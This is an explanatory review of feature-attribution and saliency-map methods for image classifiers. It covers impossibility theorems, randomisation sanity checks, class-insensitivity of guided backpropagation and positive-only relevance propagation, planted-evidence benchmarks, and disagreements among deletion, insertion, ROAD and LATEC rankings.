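Han and colleagues have a stronger objection to methods that switch continuous inputs fully on or off, since these can miss what happens in between. If a score were $\sin(\pi a)$, where $a$ is a patch's brightness, it would be 0 whether the patch was black ($a = 0$) or fully visible ($a = 1$), but 1 at half brightness.

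They tested their predictions on two tables of data, one on life expectancy in different countries and one on credit applications, but not on images. For a neural network, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. Each group of methods did best when the alterations resembled its own neighbourhood. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when they set the features to zero, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise instead.

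### What complete maps can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP can fail even at the image being explained. Their theorem concerns a user who sees a feature's attribution and has to decide which of two ways the score behaves as that feature changes within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. For example, the user might have to decide whether the score rises or falls as a patch brightens.

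The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means here that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value the method would give to its function alone.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values in question. A black baseline meets this condition unless the patch is itself nearly black.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the image with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

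Under these conditions, every rule for deciding between the two behaviours from the attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second. Each is the lowest value across all the models in the class. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, and no rule can do better than 0.5 on both at once.

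To see why, take a single patch with a brightness of 0.5 and a black baseline. Completeness forces its value to be the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0. The user wants to know how the score behaves between 0.4 and 0.6. A network can compute any of these three functions:

| Model | Score between 0.4 and 0.6, at brightness $x$ | Score at 0 | Attribution at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ (rises) | 0 | 0.5 |
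| B | $1 - x$ (falls) | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | $x$ (rises) | 0.5 | 0 |

In each model, a straight line joins the score at 0 to the score at 0.4. Models A and B have the same attribution, but brightening the patch raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. Model C behaves like A near the photograph but has an attribution of zero. The general proof uses the same construction, fixing any behaviour near the image and then adjusting the score further away until the attribution has the desired value. If the photograph has other patches, the linearity condition keeps their contributions separate.

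So a positive share doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the score, and a zero share doesn't mean that the score ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on how the treatment appeared to influence survival.

### What the theorem leaves open

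Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness and linearity, and all complete and linear methods give the same attributions on the models that the proof constructs. Agreement between two such maps therefore does not rule out this failure. Some summaries also overstate the theorem. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable, but the theorem implies neither claim.

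The theorem also doesn't make the attributions false. In models A and B, 0.5 is the correct value for how far the score falls when the patch turns black, but it doesn't measure how the score responds to small changes.

Methods that aren't complete can answer that question. The gradient is 1 in model A and −1 in model B, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can identify whether the score is sensitive to small enough changes. How small depends on the model, and the gradient map doesn't show it. In the three-patch example, the zero gradients for $a$ and $b$ hold only until the two patches' total brightness has fallen by 0.5.

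The theorem also does not cover narrow classes of models. In a linear model, for example, a feature's share reveals its weight if the feature differs from its baseline value. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a related but broader conclusion, that a single local explanation reveals nothing tangible about a model's decision function unless something else guarantees that the function is simple or the explanation is stable. The paper also expresses doubt that such explanations, in their present form, would be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act.

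The theorem describes only the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested how often the problem arises in trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained small images: handwritten digits, clothing and the ten object classes of CIFAR-10. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked how well the attributions predicted whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

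SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, all five methods were close to guessing, so using a method without completeness didn't help. The image experiments tested ten single pixels per image, and the SHAP software hid pixels in groups to save computation. These results don't show whether a map can identify an important region, such as a dog's face.

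Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect with over 90% sensitivity whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. The estimate assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Simpler questions need far fewer runs. Two runs, with the single patch at brightness 0.45 and then 0.55, are enough to distinguish model A from model B.

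## Which differences are faults in a method?

To show that a method is faulty, and doesn't just measure a different kind of importance, researchers need a case where they know how its map should behave. They can change the model and check whether the map changes too, or plant evidence in the images and check whether the map highlights it.

### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses two tests of the first kind. The weight test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down towards the pixels. If the map of a photograph stays the same after all the weights have been replaced, it can't reveal what the network had learned.

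The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can only have memorised these labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. A method that gives this network the same map as one trained on the correct labels doesn't reflect the relationship between images and labels.

The largest network in the tests was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. Its weights were randomised in 17 steps. The other networks were small ones for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The maps were compared using four measures: Spearman's rank correlation with and without absolute values, structural similarity, and a correlation of the edge directions in the two maps.

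The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which incorporates its maps.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights, but with absolute values the maps stayed similar, and a bird was still recognisable after several steps. These methods multiply a derivative by the pixel's value or its distance from the baseline, and neither of those changes when the weights do. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and its derivative changes from 2 to −2. Its value in the signed map changes from 1.8 to −1.8, but its absolute value is still 1.8.

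Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in 2018 that the test should use signed values and that their method then passes. This reply is fair for a method whose signs have a meaning, but it doesn't help users whose software displays absolute values, because they may see a convincing bird in the heat map whether or not the network has learned anything.

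Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. When measured by structural similarity, its maps and those of guided backpropagation changed the least, perhaps because coarse, smooth maps have little detail to change.

### Edges without training

A map can look sensible even for an untrained network because convolutional layers respond differently at edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows this with a network that applies one small filter, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. In this network, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on.

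A gradient can mark an edge even if nobody trained the filter to detect anything. Suppose a row of six pixels has brightness 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and an arbitrary filter computes twice a pixel's brightness minus that of its right-hand neighbour. The filter's output is positive everywhere except at the third pixel, where it is $2 \times 0.1 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so the ReLU is off at that pixel. Away from the ends of the row, the derivative of the summed ReLU outputs with respect to a pixel in a uniform area is $2 - 1 = 1$. At the edge, it is −1 for the third pixel and 2 for the fourth.

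An edge detector uses no model, yet it produces pictures very similar to some heat maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a dog in a heat map may conclude that the network recognised the dog, when the map shows only the dog's edges.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Guided backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, this rule approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the user chooses.

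A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) shows why. Suppose there are many filters of four kinds, with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two kinds respond to the patch. The weights above them are random, so half the filters of each kind receive a signal of +1 and the other half receive −1.

- Guided backpropagation keeps the filters that responded and received a positive signal. One filter of each such kind gives $(1, 1) + (1, -1) = (2, 0)$, which is the patch itself at twice the brightness.
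- In the plain gradient, the positive and negative signals cancel on average, which leaves random noise.
- Deconvnet keeps every filter with a positive signal, whether or not it responded. The four kinds cancel on average, which again leaves noise.

With max-pooling, deconvnet also begins to redraw the image, because the backward pass sends the signal only to the largest response in each window, which usually comes from a filter that responded. Nie and colleagues confirmed this by adding a max-pooling layer to a random network.

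In a trained network, guided backpropagation reconstructs only part of the image. The early filters respond mainly to edges, so the map leaves out patches without edges and looks as if the method had selected the important parts. When Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained weights up to the start of its last convolutional block and randomised the rest, the map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's.

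Another test changed the chosen class without changing the network. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more with the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation or deconvnet. In a separate experiment, an almost invisible change to a picture of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps hardly changed.

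### Why positive-only rules forget the class

Layer-wise relevance propagation has a similar problem when it ignores negative contributions. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) write the backward step through each layer as a matrix $Z_l$ that distributes relevance among the layer's inputs. Ignoring negative contributions makes every entry of these matrices zero or positive. The map is the product of the matrices applied to a vector $v$ of the relevance at the top layer.

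They prove that, under mild conditions, a product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1:

$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \to c\,\gamma^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v \to (\gamma^{\top} v)\, c.$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the starting relevance $v$ can change the strength of the map or flip its sign, but not change its pattern $c$. Software that scales each map to its own maximum removes the difference in strength.

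For example, suppose a late layer has one unit for muzzles and one for whiskers. The map for "boxer" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the map for "tiger cat" starts with all of it on the second. Each layer below also has two units and distributes relevance with the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3\\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Layers passed | Relevance for "boxer" | Relevance for "tiger cat" |
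|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.428, 0.572) |

The maps started from opposite evidence but are almost identical after five layers. Each step mixes the relevance in positive proportions, so the two vectors can only move closer together. Negative entries can prevent this convergence.

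Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images for each. They started the backward pass from random relevance vectors and measured how closely the results aligned. Nearly all the modified rules reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. These included positive-only relevance propagation, deconvnet, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, a method that tries to separate signal from noise in each layer.

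The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule with a negligible $\epsilon$, which in a ReLU network gives the same map as gradient times input. DeepLIFT's rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too.

They also compared maps of the correct class with maps of a random class. The structural similarity between the two was very close to 1 for the methods that had converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

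Combining rules only partly solves the problem. With the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, randomisation changed VGG-16's map, but it mostly changed the brightness of each area, not the details within it. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination didn't solve the problem.

Sixt and colleagues also found and confirmed a bug in the code behind *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The bug kept guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers had random weights. The correct, narrower result is that guided backpropagation depends on the early layers but not on the later ones, where the network distinguishes between classes.

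### Is randomisation a fair test?

A map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomized isn't always wrong. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map might highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. ImageNet photographs also tend to have one object in the middle.

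They therefore designed three tasks in which the two maps should differ. In the first, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, images contained a digit and a shape, and separate networks learned to identify one or the other. The third joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On all three tasks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and the random networks. In the tasks with two objects, the trained networks' maps highlighted the correct one.

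Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient. However, they present example maps rather than scores, and they compared whole networks, whose early layers also differed. Guided backpropagation responds to early layers, so their result is compatible with the method's failure to distinguish two classes in the same network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures change. Structural similarity contains the factor

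$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and $C_2$ is 0.01, two maps of unrelated noise get about 0.005, while two maps with a covariance of 0.5 get about 0.5. A random-number generator would therefore do extremely well on the test. This favours the plain gradient, whose maps are noisy to begin with.

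Their second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the model unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the score, whatever weights the upper layers have. Units that respond strongly also tend to remain important. Suppose one unit is ten times as active as another and both get random weights. If the stronger unit contributes positively, the weaker one has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. In a ResNet, skip connections carry information past the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

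They also replaced the regions each map marked as most important with blurred copies, and found that guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This doesn't show that those maps explain a particular class, because in photographs with one main object, a method that redraws the prominent edges may often select the right region without using the part of the network that chose the label. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) traces both results, the success on occlusion tests and the insensitivity to random weights, to a shared rule that filters out negative values.

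Binder and colleagues accept the test as a check of whether randomizing the weights changes a map at all, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass. This seems the right use for it. Their objections also don't apply to the class comparisons, because both Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues changed only the class and kept the same trained network.

Later versions of the test are meant to avoid the problem with noise. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the model's weights are randomized. If the map's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are, rises from 5 to 6, the score is 0.2. A method that always produces noise scores near zero because its maps are as complex before the weights are randomized as after.

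*Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the original comparison but leaves out structural similarity, citing Binder and colleagues. It still uses absolute values for its rank correlation, so the objection about signs applies. It also reports that LIME and KernelSHAP correctly gave completely uniform maps for a fully randomised ResNet-50, because the network's output no longer depended on any superpixel.

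### Shifting the input by a constant

Another test changes the model and its input together so that the prediction stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, add a constant to every input and adjust the first layer's bias to cancel it. They argue that a reliable map should not change, because the two networks respond to each photograph in the same way.

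The model $F(x) = 2x$ gives a score of 2 for an input of 1. Adding 3 to the input makes it 4, and the model $G(x) = 2x - 6$ then gives the same score.

| Method | Original model, input 1 | Shifted model, input 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted as well | 2 | 2 |

Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 fails the test, but both of its results are correct. The actual score is 2 in both models. An input of 0 scores 0 in the original model, which is 2 less than the actual score, and −6 in the shifted model, which is 8 less. The number 0 stands for a different image in each model, and moving the baseline by 3, the same amount as the input, removes the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat sensitivity to the baseline as a consequence of a choice that researchers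 should report.

This defence is weaker for gradient times input, which always uses zero as its reference. A developer who changes how the software scales brightness can change the map without changing any predictions. The method still compares the input with zero, but zero may not correspond to any image that interests the user.

### Evidence placed on purpose

The second kind of test uses images or models in which researchers control where the evidence is. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (BAM), paste objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes. They train two networks on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. The scene network may still use the dog, but it should rely on it less than the object network does, so a good method should give the dog more importance for the object network.

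In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) make sure that a network depends on a feature they plant. They reassign labels so that the original image no longer predicts them, then add a feature, such as a watermark, that does. With two equally common classes and random labels, a network that ignores the watermark can't expect more than 50% accuracy on new images, so one that reaches 95% must be using it. The researchers found several deficiencies in the saliency maps they tested this way.

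Researchers can also make some areas irrelevant by design. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arrange several photographs in a grid and build networks in which a class score can depend on only some of the cells. Any importance a method assigns outside those cells is an error. Grad-CAM can make this error because it gives each feature a single weight across the whole grid, so a feature that supports the class in a connected cell also gets credit in a disconnected one. HiResCAM would give the disconnected cell zero importance.

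Rao and colleagues also compare methods at the same layers of a network. Users normally apply Grad-CAM to a late layer and integrated gradients to the pixels, so part of the difference between the two methods' maps comes from the choice of layer.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds of 50 invented species, which differ in five parts: beak, eyes, wings, legs and tail. The software can render a bird again without its beak, so removing the beak leaves no grey square or hole in the image. The benchmark checks a method by comparing the resulting drop in the network's score with the beak's importance in the map. It covers 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. However, the reference answer is the effect of removing a part, which a plain gradient does not measure.

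In all these tests, the researchers know what they planted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on artificial signals and tested whether explanations would reveal them to a user who didn't know what to look for (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They found the methods ineffective in this situation, especially for signals without a clear location, such as a blurred background. Some maps also appeared to show reliance on a signal that the network didn't use. Success with a known watermark is therefore weak evidence that a heat map will expose an unknown shortcut.

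### Finding AI edits in product photographs

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested heat maps on a network that detects AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. They used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region, and compared the maps with three controls that don't use the network: random values, a blob in the centre and the edges of the image.

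The first column of numbers below shows how much further the detector's score fell when the highlighted regions were blurred than when the blurred regions came from a random map. The other columns compare each map with the region the tool was supposed to change. Average precision measures how well the map's ranking of pixels separates that region from the rest of the image.

| Map | Extra fall in score | Average precision | Share of positive importance inside the edit | Peak inside the edit |
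|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.170 | 0.168 | 7.5% |
| Centre | 0.037 | 0.462 | 0.216 | 56.0% |
| Edges | 0.015 | 0.380 | 0.252 | 65.0% |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 | 0.287 | 60.5% |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.360 | 0.195 | 42.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.180 | 0.207 | 17.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | 0.112 | 0.084 | 9.8% |
| Their region-based ensemble | 0.155 | 0.466 | 0.226 | 44.0% |

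The best map only matched the centre blob on average precision. On the location of the peak, the edge map beat every method that produced a usable map for all 200 photographs. But four methods, led by occlusion, beat the best control on the share of importance inside the edit.

Kuturin and colleagues think the controls did well because of the dataset, since a large edit almost always covers the centre. On the 58 photographs with small edits, their ensemble had an average precision of 0.336, against 0.290 for the centre blob. On the eight with the largest edits, the blob had the higher average precision, 0.925 against 0.743.

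A map that misses the edit may still be faithful to the detector. The detector recognised only 75 of the 200 photographs as fake, and its developers built it for fully generated images, whose traces can be spread over the whole picture. The reference regions are also imprecise. For one editing tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the intended region.

In the blurring test, 12 of 17 maps did better than random, but the centre and edge controls did not. With an earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, no map did better than the random one. A method can seem useless because the model hardly responds to the images. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of methods holds only for the detector used in the test.

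### Wrong answer or different question?

The clearest faults are in guided backpropagation, deconvnet in networks with max-pooling, and relevance propagation that uses positive-only rules throughout. Their maps barely change when the user chooses a different class. The maps may still show which visible structures pass through the early layers, but they don't explain why the network preferred "boxer" to "tiger cat". Guided Grad-CAM gets its differences between classes from Grad-CAM, so its fine detail deserves no more trust than guided backpropagation's.

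Grad-CAM is at fault only where its averaging misplaces the evidence, which doesn't happen at the last convolutional layer of networks such as ResNet-50.

Attention rollout and Eigen-CAM also give every class the same map, but this isn't a fault because neither method is meant to use the class. Rollout estimates how information moves between patches, and Eigen-CAM shows the dominant pattern in a layer. Labelling either map "evidence for boxer" would be a mistake. The integrated gradients map changes with the baseline, and the plain gradient is zero where the score has saturated, but neither of these is a fault in the method.

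## Do the standard tests show which method is best?

Tests that use randomised weights or planted evidence can expose particular faults, but they don't rank the methods that pass. To rank methods, researchers mostly use tests that work on any model and photograph and don't require a known right answer.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test hides the most important pixels first, so a good map should make the score fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good map should make the score rise quickly. If $x^-_k$ is the image after $k$ steps of hiding, $x^+_k$ the image after $k$ steps of restoring, and $L$ the number of steps, then

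$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^-_k), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^+_k).$$

Each result approximates the area under the curve of the class score $f$. Low deletion scores and high insertion scores are good.

Suppose a photograph shows two boxer dogs, and the model gives "boxer" a score of 1 if the head and body of the same dog are both visible, and 0 otherwise. Map A ranks the parts dog by dog: left head, left body, right head, right body. Map B ranks the heads first: left head, right head, left body, right body.

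| Parts hidden or restored | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Map B scores better on deletion because hiding both heads leaves neither dog intact. Map A scores better on insertion because it reveals one whole dog after two steps. A map does well on deletion if it finds what the prediction needs, and on insertion if it finds what is enough to produce the prediction.

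The deletion and insertion tests can rank real maps just as differently. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared 11 established methods on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-50, integrated gradients had the best deletion score (0.065) and the worst insertion score (0.154). Grad-CAM scored 0.139 on deletion and 0.563 on insertion. Integrated gradients tends to mark scattered pixels. Hiding these probably disrupts the whole image, while restoring them leaves specks on a black background. A researcher who reported only one test could make either method look clearly better than the other.

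The results also depend on where the test stops. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, stop deletion after hiding 15% of the pixels, so only the top of the ranking affects the score. The transformer comparisons by Chefer and colleagues and Bousselham and colleagues hide up to 90%.

Gevaert and colleagues also point out that both tests ignore the other classes. If hiding some pixels lowers "boxer" from 0.5 to 0.45 but raises "mastiff" from 0.3 to 0.5, the deletion curve hardly drops, even though the model now predicts "mastiff". They therefore add a measure that counts how many pixels the test must hide before the model picks another class.

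### Retraining the model or improving the fill

The objection that masked photographs are too unfamiliar to the model applies to these tests as much as to occlusion and RISE.

Gevaert and colleagues checked how much the fill matters by repeating the tests on ImageNet with the dataset's average colour, blur and random noise as fills. Deletion scores from different fills correlated at 0.75 to 0.87. Insertion scores from average colour and blur correlated at 0.89, but scores from noise correlated with those two at only 0.54 and 0.60.

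Hooker and colleagues (2019) answered the objection with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher hides the pixels that a method ranks highest in each photograph in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered photographs and measures its accuracy. The new model has learned from photographs with hidden pixels, so unfamiliarity cannot explain a loss of accuracy.

Hooker and colleagues reported that averaging over noisy copies, as in SmoothGrad and VarGrad, could improve a method's maps. But Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, found no substantial gain in faithfulness using their own set of tests.

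ROAR also measures what information the data contain rather than what the original model uses. Suppose a boxer's face and its red collar each identify the breed perfectly, and the original model uses only the collar. A faithful map ranks the collar first. Once ROAR hides the collar, the new model learns to use the face and its accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful map scores no better than one that highlights the sofa in the background. Gevaert and colleagues exclude ROAR for this reason. They add that the hidden area can itself be informative. In this example, a collar-shaped grey band would still identify every boxer.

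ROAR also takes far more computation than deletion. Comparing ten methods at five levels of removal requires 50 training runs.

ROAD ("remove and debias"), by Rong and colleagues (2022), keeps the original model and fills each hidden pixel with a noisy estimate from its neighbours. A pixel with a brightness of 0.2 among neighbours that average 0.6 gets a value near 0.6, which makes the hole less conspicuous. The estimate is often close to the original for an isolated pixel, but it is less reliable in the middle of a large hole, where there are no visible pixels nearby. ROAD should therefore give better scores to maps that mark compact regions than to maps that mark scattered pixels.

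### Which maps do well on which tests?

Researchers can check this with LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues. It applies 17 methods and 20 measures to images, 3D scans and 3D point clouds, with three datasets and three models for each kind of data. This gives 7,560 combinations, 2,700 of them for images, each covering 50 samples. Eleven measures test faithfulness, six test robustness (whether a map stays stable when the input changes slightly), and three test complexity (how few pixels the map marks).

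The table gives some of the ranks for images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst. Region perturbation resembles deletion but hides whole areas instead of pixels.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Region perturbation | ROAD | Average of 11 faithfulness ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Expected gradients | 4 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 7.5 |
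| Chefer and colleagues' method | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8 | 10 | 9 | 17 | 7.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 12 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 12 | 3 | 8 | 9.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 16 | 16 | 17 | 11 | 14.3 |

ROAD favours coarse maps. The three class activation methods and the three attention-based methods in the benchmark took the top six places. On deletion, the top five were all pixel-level methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, expected gradients and gradient times input. Klein and colleagues found that the ROAD and deletion rankings were negatively correlated. ROAD's fill may be more realistic, but replacing deletion with ROAD also replaces a preference for pixel-level maps with a preference for coarse ones.

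Occlusion ranked 3rd on region perturbation but 15th on deletion. Klein and colleagues explain that region perturbation and occlusion both cover areas with a fixed value. If the areas are the same size as occlusion's square and the squares don't overlap, the test nearly repeats the method's calculation. A good result then means the map predicts the effect of covering areas of that size. The match is deliberate for AHA and MDA, which optimise deletion and insertion scores directly.

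LATEC also puts signed methods, which mark evidence both for and against a class, at a disadvantage. Klein and colleagues compare only positive importance, because class activation maps contain nothing else, so a signed method gets no credit for correctly marking the cat as evidence against "boxer".

### Do the measures agree?

For each combination of method, dataset and model, Klein and colleagues tested whether different measures gave the method more similar ranks than expected by chance. On images, the measures passed this test in 89% of cases for KernelSHAP, 80% for DeepSHAP and 77% for expected gradients, but in only about 27% for occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT.

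The three complexity measures always agreed with each other, which raises all these averages. Considered separately, the faithfulness measures agreed in every case for expected gradients and in no case for occlusion. Measures can also agree that a method does poorly, as most did in ranking KernelSHAP near the bottom.

Klein and colleagues list 18 earlier studies and find contradictory verdicts on several methods, including Grad-CAM. In their own tests, Grad-CAM ranks from 3rd to 12th depending on the measure of faithfulness, so a study with one or two measures could easily have rated it well or badly. They judge its faithfulness average and its robustness high on images, but both were poor on 3D scans. The rankings of class activation methods also varied more between models than those of most other methods.

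Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice. On images, it had the best average rank for robustness (4.2) and the second best for faithfulness, behind DeepSHAP. But on point clouds, seven of the other 13 methods had better average ranks for faithfulness.

Expected gradients also came last on all three complexity measures for images, and layer-wise relevance propagation came first. Klein and colleagues distrust these measures because they treat each pixel separately. A map with 100 scattered pixels counts as simpler than one with a compact patch of 500, although most people would find the patch easier to read.

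### Another benchmark, another winner

Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most of their measures correlated only weakly with each other. Coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some measures, and fine-grained methods such as DeepLIFT and expected gradients did well on others.

In a worked example on ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found that Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the measures they had selected but did clearly worse on IROF, which hides whole segments of the image. In LATEC's image results, DeepSHAP beat Grad-CAM on eight of the 11 faithfulness measures, and Grad-CAM was ahead on the other three, including IROF. Gevaert and colleagues also judged KernelSHAP and LIME comparable to the leading methods on ImageNet, but these two methods had the worst average ranks for faithfulness in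 LATEC. The two benchmarks used different networks, images and settings. Klein and colleagues say that LIME's and KernelSHAP's results depend strongly on how the software divides the image into parts, which could explain some of the difference for those two methods.

Which method scores best can depend on the dataset, even with the same software. Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP, which takes more computation than DeepLIFT, scored better than it on 60–80% of ImageNet images for most measures. The two were close on CIFAR-10, and DeepLIFT scored better on most images of handwritten digits.

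The ranking of methods also changed from one image to the next. Gevaert and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the order is random. In a pilot run with 64 ImageNet images, they discarded every measure whose alpha was below 0.3. They advise developers to run a similar pilot on their own data, keep consistent measures that don't duplicate each other, and then compare a few methods directly. This finds the method that does best on the chosen measures, but developers still have to decide whether those measures fit their question.

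### A high score by another route

Zhang and McMillan looked for the map with the highest insertion score. For each photograph, their procedure searches for a nested series of masks that keep the class score high while showing less and less of the image, then averages the masks into a map. The resulting maps look like scattered fragments, but on ImageNet with ResNet-50 they reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best of the 11 established methods.

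To find out how the fragments produced such high scores, Zhang and McMillan went inside the model:

1. They took the unaltered photograph and switched off feature maps in a late layer one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the class probability had fallen by half.
2. They repeated the insertion test with those feature maps switched off.
3. They divided the new insertion score by the original one.

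The result was 0.82 for the optimised maps and between 0.38 and 0.46 for the other methods. The optimised maps kept most of their score without the features that had supported the original prediction, so the model must have predicted "boxer" from other features. Switching off the same number of random feature maps changed almost nothing.

Even when it started from an entirely black image, which contained no evidence for any class, the search made ResNet-50 predict the requested class for 97.1% of the classes tested.

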